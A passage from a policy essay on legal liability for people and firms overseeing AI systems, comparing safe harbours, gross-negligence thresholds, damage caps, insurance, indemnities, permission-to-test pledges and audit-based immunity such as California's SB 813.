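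In 2006, floods killed people in the Italian province of Vibo Valentia after forecasts missed the storm. Prosecutors pursued the officials responsible for warnings in a case that lasted more than three years. In *The legal status of Uncertainty*, Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues (2011) counted the weather alerts that Italian authorities issued during the case.

| Year | Alerts | Very heavy rain events | Alerts counted as false |
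|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 54 | 34 | 37% |
| 2007 | 49 | 9 | 82% |
| 2008 | 80 | 24 | 70% |
| 2009 | 131 | 46 | 65% |

Alerts more than doubled. Altamura and colleagues suspect that officials were protecting themselves, and the researchers worry that people will stop responding to warnings.

The figures are weak evidence for this. Altamura and colleagues say that four years of data are too few to be robust. Italy's regions gained full control over alerts only in September 2005, so part of the growth may reflect a new system coming into use. The share of false alerts also fell after 2007, while the case was still going on. The percentages come from subtracting the number of events from the number of alerts, which assumes that an alert preceded every event. They therefore don't show whether the additional alerts warned of storms that officials would previously have missed, which is the main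 information needed to judge whether those alerts were excessive.

### Defensive medicine

*Defensive medicine* means tests, treatments or refusals to treat that a doctor chooses mainly to avoid being sued. In the Pennsylvania survey, 93% of the specialists said they practised it. Studies have found that it has a modest effect on spending. Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease and found that laws directly reducing malpractice liability cut hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers could not sue over their care but their families could. Immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, and patients did no worse.

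Changing only the standard of care seems to have had less effect in emergency rooms. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina passed laws under which emergency patients could generally win only by proving gross negligence, which is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence. Waxman and colleagues (2014) compared these states with their neighbours, using data from almost four million visits by older patients. Doctors in the three states ordered as many CT and MRI scans as before and admitted as many patients to hospital. The only saving was a 3.6% fall in charges per visit in Georgia. Doctors may not have known about the new rule, or may have feared any lawsuit, even one they would win.

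A different change in the standard did alter what doctors do. American courts once judged doctors by local custom, and many states later switched to a national standard. Frakes (2013) found that the switch closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national rate. Use rose where it had been below the national rate and fell where it had been above. A clear standard can therefore make overseers less cautious as well as more. A vague demand for expert care can't do this, because an expert held to it can't know when she may safely stop looking.

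Elmore and colleagues (2005) studied 124 radiologists who read mammograms, work similar to that of the radiologist in the hospital example. More than half said that fear of lawsuits had moderately or greatly increased the number of biopsies they recommended, and about a third had considered giving up mammography. They greatly overestimated their chance of being sued. But according to their records, those who worried more, or who had been sued before, did not recall more women for further tests or raise more false alarms than the others. Fear might have made all of them more cautious, which this comparison would not reveal. Still, a hospital that wanted to know how its reviewers had responded to a new liability rule would learn more from their recall rates than from asking them.

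### AI auditors and red-teamers

No published study appears to measure whether AI auditors or red-teamers have turned down work, raised their fees or flagged more failures because injured people might sue them. Few have faced such a claim, so they have had little to react to. The legal fear they express most often is that a developer will sue them or close their accounts for testing its system without permission.

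The White House accord, under which six companies have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, could provide some evidence. The number of firms that bid, the fees they quote and the liability limits in their contracts would show how much legal risk auditors will accept. But developers usually keep such contracts private, and firms that quietly decline to bid leave no record.

Until someone collects this information, the best guide to how overseers would respond is how easily each kind can leave or bargain. A few large firms auditing the frontier developers would be in a similar position to the rating agencies in 2010. If governments came to depend on their reports, the firms could refuse heavier liability together and would probably get an exemption. A hospital radiologist will most likely stay, as most doctors have, and may order a few more scans. Freelance and volunteer red-teamers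 are the most likely to leave. They have other work and little bargaining power, and a developer could replace them with less experienced testers without the public noticing.

Overseers who write reports can also protect themselves through their wording. METR named specific gaps in Anthropic's evidence. An evaluator more worried about lawsuits could instead give a general warning that no assessment can exclude all risks. Readers would learn nothing from it about the model being assessed, because it is true of every model.

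## Ways to demand expert care while limiting personal exposure

The law can require expert care from an overseer without making her pay personally for every lapse. American regulators tried this with company directors after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, and their rule is the closest precedent for AI oversight.

### The financial expert on the audit committee

A company's audit committee is a group of directors who oversee its accounts and its outside auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the SEC to make companies disclose whether this committee included a financial expert and, if not, why not. Much of the opposition to the draft rule came from fear that naming an expert would suggest she had more responsibility than her colleagues.

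They had some reason to worry. Iurato (2001), in *Warning! A Position on the Audit Committee Could Mean Greater Exposure*, described cases in which courts had already held audit committee members to a higher standard than other outside directors. An American Bar Association committee (2002) predicted that many qualified directors would refuse the title, and asked for protection in the text of the rule.

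The SEC (2003) still required companies to name the expert but added a safe harbour with three parts:

- the named director does not count as an "expert" for any purpose, including section 11 of the Securities Act, which imposes liability for false statements in documents registering securities;
- being named gives her no greater duties or liability than she would have had as a member of the committee and board anyway;
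- naming her does not change the duties or liability of any other director.

The SEC reasoned that Congress had asked only for disclosure and had shown no intention of changing anyone's duties. It thought audit committees would work less well and investors would suffer if courts held experts liable because of their title. The last part of the safe harbour also stops the other directors from leaving the accounts to the expert.

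The rule keeps the title from adding to a director's duties, but it does not clearly do the same for her expertise. Her duties are those she would have without the title, so if state law already expects her to use what she knows about accounting, she still has to use it. The American Bar Association committee wanted this result, with state law deciding how a director's sophistication affects her duties. In its explanation of the rule, the SEC seemed to go further, saying that whether someone is such an expert should not alter her duties under federal or state law.

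Commissioner Paul Atkins (2003), in *Remarks at Commission Open Meeting*, supported the rule but doubted the safe harbour would work. He noted that the agency could not control state courts or juries, which might "run with this title", and compared the expert to a deer with a bull's-eye on its chest. He wondered how insurers would price the role, and whether companies would pay the expert so much more than other directors that people would question her independence. Some companies had already told him they would not name an expert and would instead hire consultants for difficult accounting questions.

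### A director who knew too much

The following year, a Delaware court held a director liable partly because of his financial expertise. *In re Emerging Communications* (2004) concerned a 1998 buyout in which a telecommunications company's controlling shareholder, Jeffrey Prosser, paid minority shareholders $10.25 a share for stock the court valued at $38.05. A financial adviser had told the directors the price was fair, but neither the adviser nor the directors negotiating for the minority had seen the company's latest projections.

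The company's charter protected directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Four directors who had approved the deal escaped liability on that ground, including the chief negotiator, whom the judge found careless. The judge held another director, Salvatore Muoio, liable. Muoio had worked for over a decade as a securities analyst and fund manager, specialising in communications companies. He had told the chief negotiator that the shareholders might be able to get up to $20 a share, then voted for $10.25 without objecting.

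The other directors could plausibly say they had relied on the adviser. Muoio could not, because he knew at least as much about the industry as the adviser did. He also had a $200,000 annual retainer from one of Prosser's businesses and hoped for more work. The judge concluded, "albeit with reluctance", that Muoio had either put his own interests first or consciously ignored his duty to the shareholders. Muoio had to prove that he had been merely careless, and he failed to.

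The court used Muoio's expertise as evidence of what he knew and why he voted as he did, but it did not hold that experts owe more care than other directors. Lawyers writing on Mondaq nevertheless advised directors to consider their own expertise and that of their colleagues. The SEC's safe harbour did not exist in 1998 and would probably not have helped Muoio, because the case against him rested on what he knew rather than on a title he held.

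A hospital could adapt the safe harbour by naming a radiologist its "AI safety lead" and stating that the title adds nothing to her legal duties. This would protect her from the argument that her title obliged her to catch a colleague's error. It would not, and should not, protect her if she had read a warning about the old scanner and ignored it. The safe harbour is a poor fit for auditors, because they sell certificates based on their claimed expertise and patients depend on that claim.

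### Volunteers and people who help in emergencies

Under the US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, volunteers for non-profit organisations or government bodies are generally not liable for harm they cause through ordinary carelessness while acting within their role. They lose this protection if they act with gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct, if they lack a licence that the work requires, or if they receive payments or benefits worth more than $500 a year, not counting expenses.

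A volunteer who tests a charity's chatbot would therefore usually be protected, however skilled she is. Someone who tests a commercial developer's medical program without pay would not be, because the developer is not a non-profit. Paid staff at a non-profit evaluator such as METR would not be protected either.

The Act protects the volunteer but not the charity. Someone injured by the chatbot can still sue the charity, so it still has a reason to supervise its testers. The charity can also sue the volunteer.

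Immunity from liability may encourage people to volunteer. Horwitz and Mead's *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished* (2009) found a large positive correlation between state immunity laws and volunteering. States with more volunteers may also have been quicker to pass such laws, so the correlation does not show how many people the laws persuaded to volunteer.

Every American state has a *Good Samaritan law*, which protects people from liability when they help in an emergency without expecting payment, usually unless they are grossly negligent. These laws would rarely protect an AI overseer, because most exclude people who already owe the victim care, and a problem such as a slow-growing tumour is not an emergency. They might protect an outside engineer who switches off an AI system that is giving a patient too much of a drug, but many cover only medical help or help at the scene of an accident.

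### Paying only for gross negligence

A legislature could extend the gross negligence threshold to paid overseers. Courts often define gross negligence as an extreme departure from reasonable care. A radiologist who signed reports without opening the images would still be liable, but one who skipped a second look that would have cost $20 and prevented $100 of expected harm probably would not be.

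This weakens the financial reason to take ordinary precautions, which make up most of an expert's work. Care may fall only slightly in practice, since the three states that adopted such a threshold for emergency care saw no fall in scans. But that result also suggests the threshold may do little to reduce defensive medicine.

A law that excuses the radiologist could also prevent the patient from recovering damages from the hospital, because vicarious liability depends on an employee's wrong. A law meant to protect only individuals should state that the employer is still liable for their ordinary negligence.

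Expertise would still matter under a gross negligence rule if courts measured how far a person's conduct fell below an expert's standard. Missing an obvious tumour might be an ordinary mistake for a family doctor but an extreme one for a chest radiologist.

### Capping the damages

A cap on damages keeps the ordinary standard of care but limits what a careless overseer pays. Germany caps what financial auditors owe for a careless statutory audit. It raised the limits in 2021 after the collapse of the payments company Wirecard, whose auditor had approved accounts showing €1.9 billion that probably never existed.

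| Audited company | Limit for ordinary negligence | Limit for gross negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Listed on a regulated market | €16 million | None |
| Unlisted bank or insurer | €4 million | €32 million |
| Other company | €1.5 million | €12 million |

An auditor who deliberately breaches its duties faces unlimited liability in all of these cases. The statute covers only the auditor's liability to the audited company and its affiliates, so investors and other outsiders need a different legal basis for a claim.

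Whether a cap weakens care depends on how much the neglected precaution costs. Suppose 10% of medical programs have a hidden fault that would cause patients $6 million of harm, and a test would reliably reveal it. An auditor that carelessly skips the test must pay for the harm up to a cap of *C*. If the test costs *B* and the chance of a fault is *p*, the auditor saves money by testing only if

*p* × *C* > *B*.

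With a $1.5 million liability cap, skipping the test costs the auditor an expected $150,000, so it will pay for a $5,000 or $100,000 test. It has no financial reason to pay for a $400,000 test, even though that test would prevent an expected $600,000 of harm. A cap is therefore most likely to discourage good audits when they are expensive relative to the cap, such as those that require months of specialist work.

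Removing or raising the cap for gross negligence, as Germany does, restores some of the incentive. An auditor that knowingly skipped the $400,000 test might face the full $6 million bill. The German exception also takes expertise into account, because ignoring a danger that any specialist would recognise is more likely to count as gross negligence.

Under the cap, if the developer were bankrupt, patients with $6 million of losses would receive only $1.5 million from a carelessly incompetent auditor. Capping compensation for bodily injury is therefore harder to defend than capping compensation for a company's financial losses, as Germany does.

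### Insurance

Insurance can give an auditor the same incentive as a cap without leaving patients uncompensated. Suppose the auditor pays the first $1.5 million of any claim (the *deductible*) and its insurer pays the rest. The auditor again expects to pay $150,000 if it skips the test, so it makes the same choices as under the cap. But patients can recover the full $6 million if the policy is large enough and covers their claims.

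Few freelance red-teamers could pay a $1.5 million deductible, but a small one gives them little reason to take expensive precautions. An insurer can partly make up for this by asking how they test and charging careless ones more, though pricing is difficult while there are few claims. The American Bar Association committee warned that the cost of insuring directors already made it hard for small companies to recruit financial experts, and small AI developers could have the same trouble recruiting overseers.

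A policy's terms can leave large gaps in cover. Many professional policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. In the hospital example, the patient learned of the cancer fourteen months after the scan. A red-teamer who had changed careers and cancelled her policy by then might have no cover unless she had paid for an extension. Some business policies also exclude harm involving generative AI.

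### Indemnity from an employer or client

An indemnity moves the cost to the organisation that hired the overseer. The freelance red-teamer in the earlier example refused a job worth $4,000 to her because her legal risk had an expected cost of $4,500. If the developer promises to pay her defence costs and any damages she owes, she accepts the job, because she bears only the harm to her reputation, which has an expected cost of $500. The developer takes on the other $4,000 of expected cost.

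The developer should usually cover a red-teamer's liability through an indemnity. It chooses which scanners she can test and decides whether to fix what she finds, so it can do more than she can to prevent the harm. The indemnity also leaves the patient's claim intact. Its main weakness is that a bankrupt developer cannot pay, so a careful red-teamer would also ask for insurance.

Employees are often already protected from personal liability for mistakes at work. English NHS hospitals cover clinical negligence claims against the doctors they employ and do not normally try to recover the money from the doctors. California requires employers to indemnify employees for losses that result directly from doing their jobs. German labour courts make an employee liable to her employer for none of the loss if her negligence was slight, part of it if ordinary, and usually all of it if gross.

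Indemnity reduces the threat of damages but leaves other reasons to be careful. An employee who never pays damages can still lose her job, her licence or her standing among colleagues. A hospital that pays for her mistakes also has a reason to check her work and give her enough time for it.

Indemnity from a client does not suit independent auditors. American securities regulators have long held that an accountant is not independent of a client that promises to cover the accountant's liability for negligence. The same reasoning applies to an AI auditor, since a developer could offer an indemnity in exchange for a less careful audit. A cap on liability set by law avoids this problem because the client has no say in it.

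### Immunity for insurers' safety inspectors

Some American states removed inspectors' liability altogether after cases such as *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope*, the building-site hoist case. Insurers had warned that such claims would discourage them from inspecting. Illinois extended employers' protection under its workers' compensation law to their insurers and to firms that advise them on safety. An injured worker receives compensation without proving fault but cannot sue the inspector for negligence.

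Wisconsin protects insurers from liability for inspections they do as part of providing insurance, even if they inspect badly. The protection does not apply if the insurer's active negligence created the danger, or if the insurer inspected under a written service contract.

The inspectors these laws protect from lawsuits have another reason to inspect well. An insurer that overlooks a dangerous hoist may have to pay the employer's claims when it falls. An AI auditor that receives a fixed fee has no comparable loss when a program fails, and Wisconsin's exception for service contracts would probably exclude it from protection anyway.

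The closest AI equivalent would be an insurer that covers a hospital's liability and sends its own specialists to examine the program. Immunity might encourage more of these inspections. But an injured patient has no equivalent of workers' compensation, so she would depend entirely on her claims against the hospital and the developer.

### Permission to test an AI system

Red-teamers who work without a developer's invitation mostly fear reprisals from the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two promises to protect them. Under the legal promise, developers would not sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find. Under the technical promise, developers would not suspend those people's accounts for testing, and an independent party could review applications for access or appeals against suspensions.

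Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council warned at a workshop that existing protections do not explicitly cover tests for non-security problems, such as discrimination or toxic answers. At the same workshop, the researcher Deborah Raji said that AI auditors lacked protection against retaliation.

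Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to find ways around their models' safeguards, though some of these programmes accept only invited or approved participants. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard pledge that AI developers can adopt to authorise good-faith testing and promise not to take legal action over it. No leading developer appears to have accepted the whole proposal, which includes independent review of account suspensions.

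None of these promises protects a red-teamer from patients' claims that she missed a failure, because the developer can waive only its own right to sue. Equally, an indemnity against patients' claims would not protect her if the developer closed her account during testing.

Permission to test is the only protection discussed here that directly helps an overseer find more failures, but it can also take away a defence. A red-teamer with no access to images from the old scanner can say that she could not have detected the fault. She loses that defence if the developer lets her test whatever she likes and she has agreed to search thoroughly. Someone who tries a few attacks in her spare time has usually made no such agreement, so protection from the developer is likely to matter much more to her than protection from patients.

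### Immunity for developers that pass an audit

Some legislators have proposed protecting developers instead of overseers. California's SB 813 began as a proposal for private bodies to certify AI systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a version in which a certificate would have given the developer civil immunity for harm the system caused. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes another draft, in which courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

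The bill stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, the non-profit behind the bill, planned to change the legal protection and expected similar bills in two other states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026.

The new law contains neither the immunity nor the presumption. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising expert auditors, but does not require any company to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

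The difference between evidence and immunity determines who pays for a negligent audit. Suppose a faulty program causes $6 million in harm to patients, and both the developer and the auditor that certified the program were careless. The table leaves out the hospital and assumes that the developer and auditor can pay whatever they owe.

| Legal effect of the audit | Developer pays patients | Auditor pays patients | Patients left with |
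|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only; auditor owes patients no duty | $6 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Developer immune; auditor owes patients no duty | Nothing | Nothing | $6 million |
| Developer immune; auditor liable up to $1.5 million | Nothing | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Developer immune; auditor fully liable | Nothing | $6 million | Nothing |

California's law resembles the first row. The developer still has to compensate patients but may recover some of the money from its auditor, depending on their contract, so it has a reason to want a thorough audit. In the second row, the developer mainly wants a certificate, and patients bear the losses from the auditor's carelessness. Full liability for the auditor would protect patients but would make audits expensive and could drive auditors out of the market. It would also put the whole loss on a party that did not build the program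 and may have seen little of it.

Besides the risks of lenient certifiers and outdated audits, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) gives another reason to be cautious about immunity: the state attorney general, who would have supervised the certifying bodies under the 2025 version, might not know when those bodies' methods had become obsolete. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still notoriously hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Immunity would make patients bear the consequences of that uncertainty.

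Haykel suggests narrower protection, such as capping a certified developer's damages or giving it immunity only from the customers who chose its product. Under the second option, a hospital that bought the product could not sue the developer, but a patient still could. This is better than full immunity because the hospital, unlike the patient, can negotiate over price and warranties.

A federal bill would put the loss on expert overseers more directly. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers immunity for errors their systems make when licensed professionals such as doctors use them. Haykel explains that legal responsibility for those errors would fall on the professionals. In return, developers would have to publish and update documentation on matters such as training data, limitations and known failure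 modes, and they would lose the immunity if they acted recklessly or fraudulently.

If a court divided the immune developer's share of a loss among the other parties at fault, a hospital and a self-employed reviewer would pay as much as if the developer were bankrupt. In the earlier $1 million example, the reviewer's bill would double to $400,000. The documentation might help a radiologist avoid errors, but it could also help prove that she should have known about those errors. She also can't repair the program.

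The RISE Act does not require an audit. It does not appear to have passed either chamber of Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Matching the protection to the overseer

An AI monitor has no money or career to protect, so the last column of the table concerns the company that operates it.

| Protection | Radiologist | Red-teamer | Auditor | AI monitor's operator |
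|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title adds no duties | Useful if the hospital names her its AI lead | Rarely matters | Conflicts with selling expertise | Not relevant |
| Volunteer and Good Samaritan laws | Only for unpaid or emergency help | Cover charity volunteers, not commercial testing | Rarely apply | Do not protect it |
| Gross negligence threshold | Excuses ordinary misses; hospital should still pay | Best suited to unpaid testers | Excuses many lapses an audit should avoid | Weakens its reason to set alerts well |
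| Damages cap | Little use if her employer pays | Makes freelance risk easier to insure | Workable if high and lifted for gross negligence | Leaves victims short |
| Indemnity | Employers often provide it | Good fit if the developer is solvent | Threatens independence | Moves loss between companies |
| Insurance | Usually through the hospital | Useful, but may have gaps | Needed, with a substantial deductible | Protects victims if the operator fails |
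| Inspection immunity | Does not apply | Unlikely to apply to paid testing | Could suit an insurer's own inspectors | Does not apply |
| Permission to test | Rarely needed | Essential for uninvited testing | Useful for uninvited audits | Not relevant |
| Immunity for an audited developer | May increase her share | May increase her share | Attracts claims the developer escapes | May increase its share |

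For a freelance red-teamer, permission to test and an indemnity from the developer work well together, because neither lowers the standard of care or reduces what patients can recover. Insurance would protect her if the developer could not pay. An auditor needs its own insurance instead of an indemnity from its client. If heavy liability might still leave nobody willing to audit, legislators could cap auditors' liability at a high amount, except for gross negligence, and keep the developer fully liable to patients for its own negligence.

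The operator of an AI monitor has the weakest claim to protection from liability, because it can choose the monitor, set the alert threshold and decide how many people will answer the alerts. It can also spread the cost of failures across its customers. Limiting the operator's liability would not persuade reluctant experts to take the work unless the operator passed that protection on to them.
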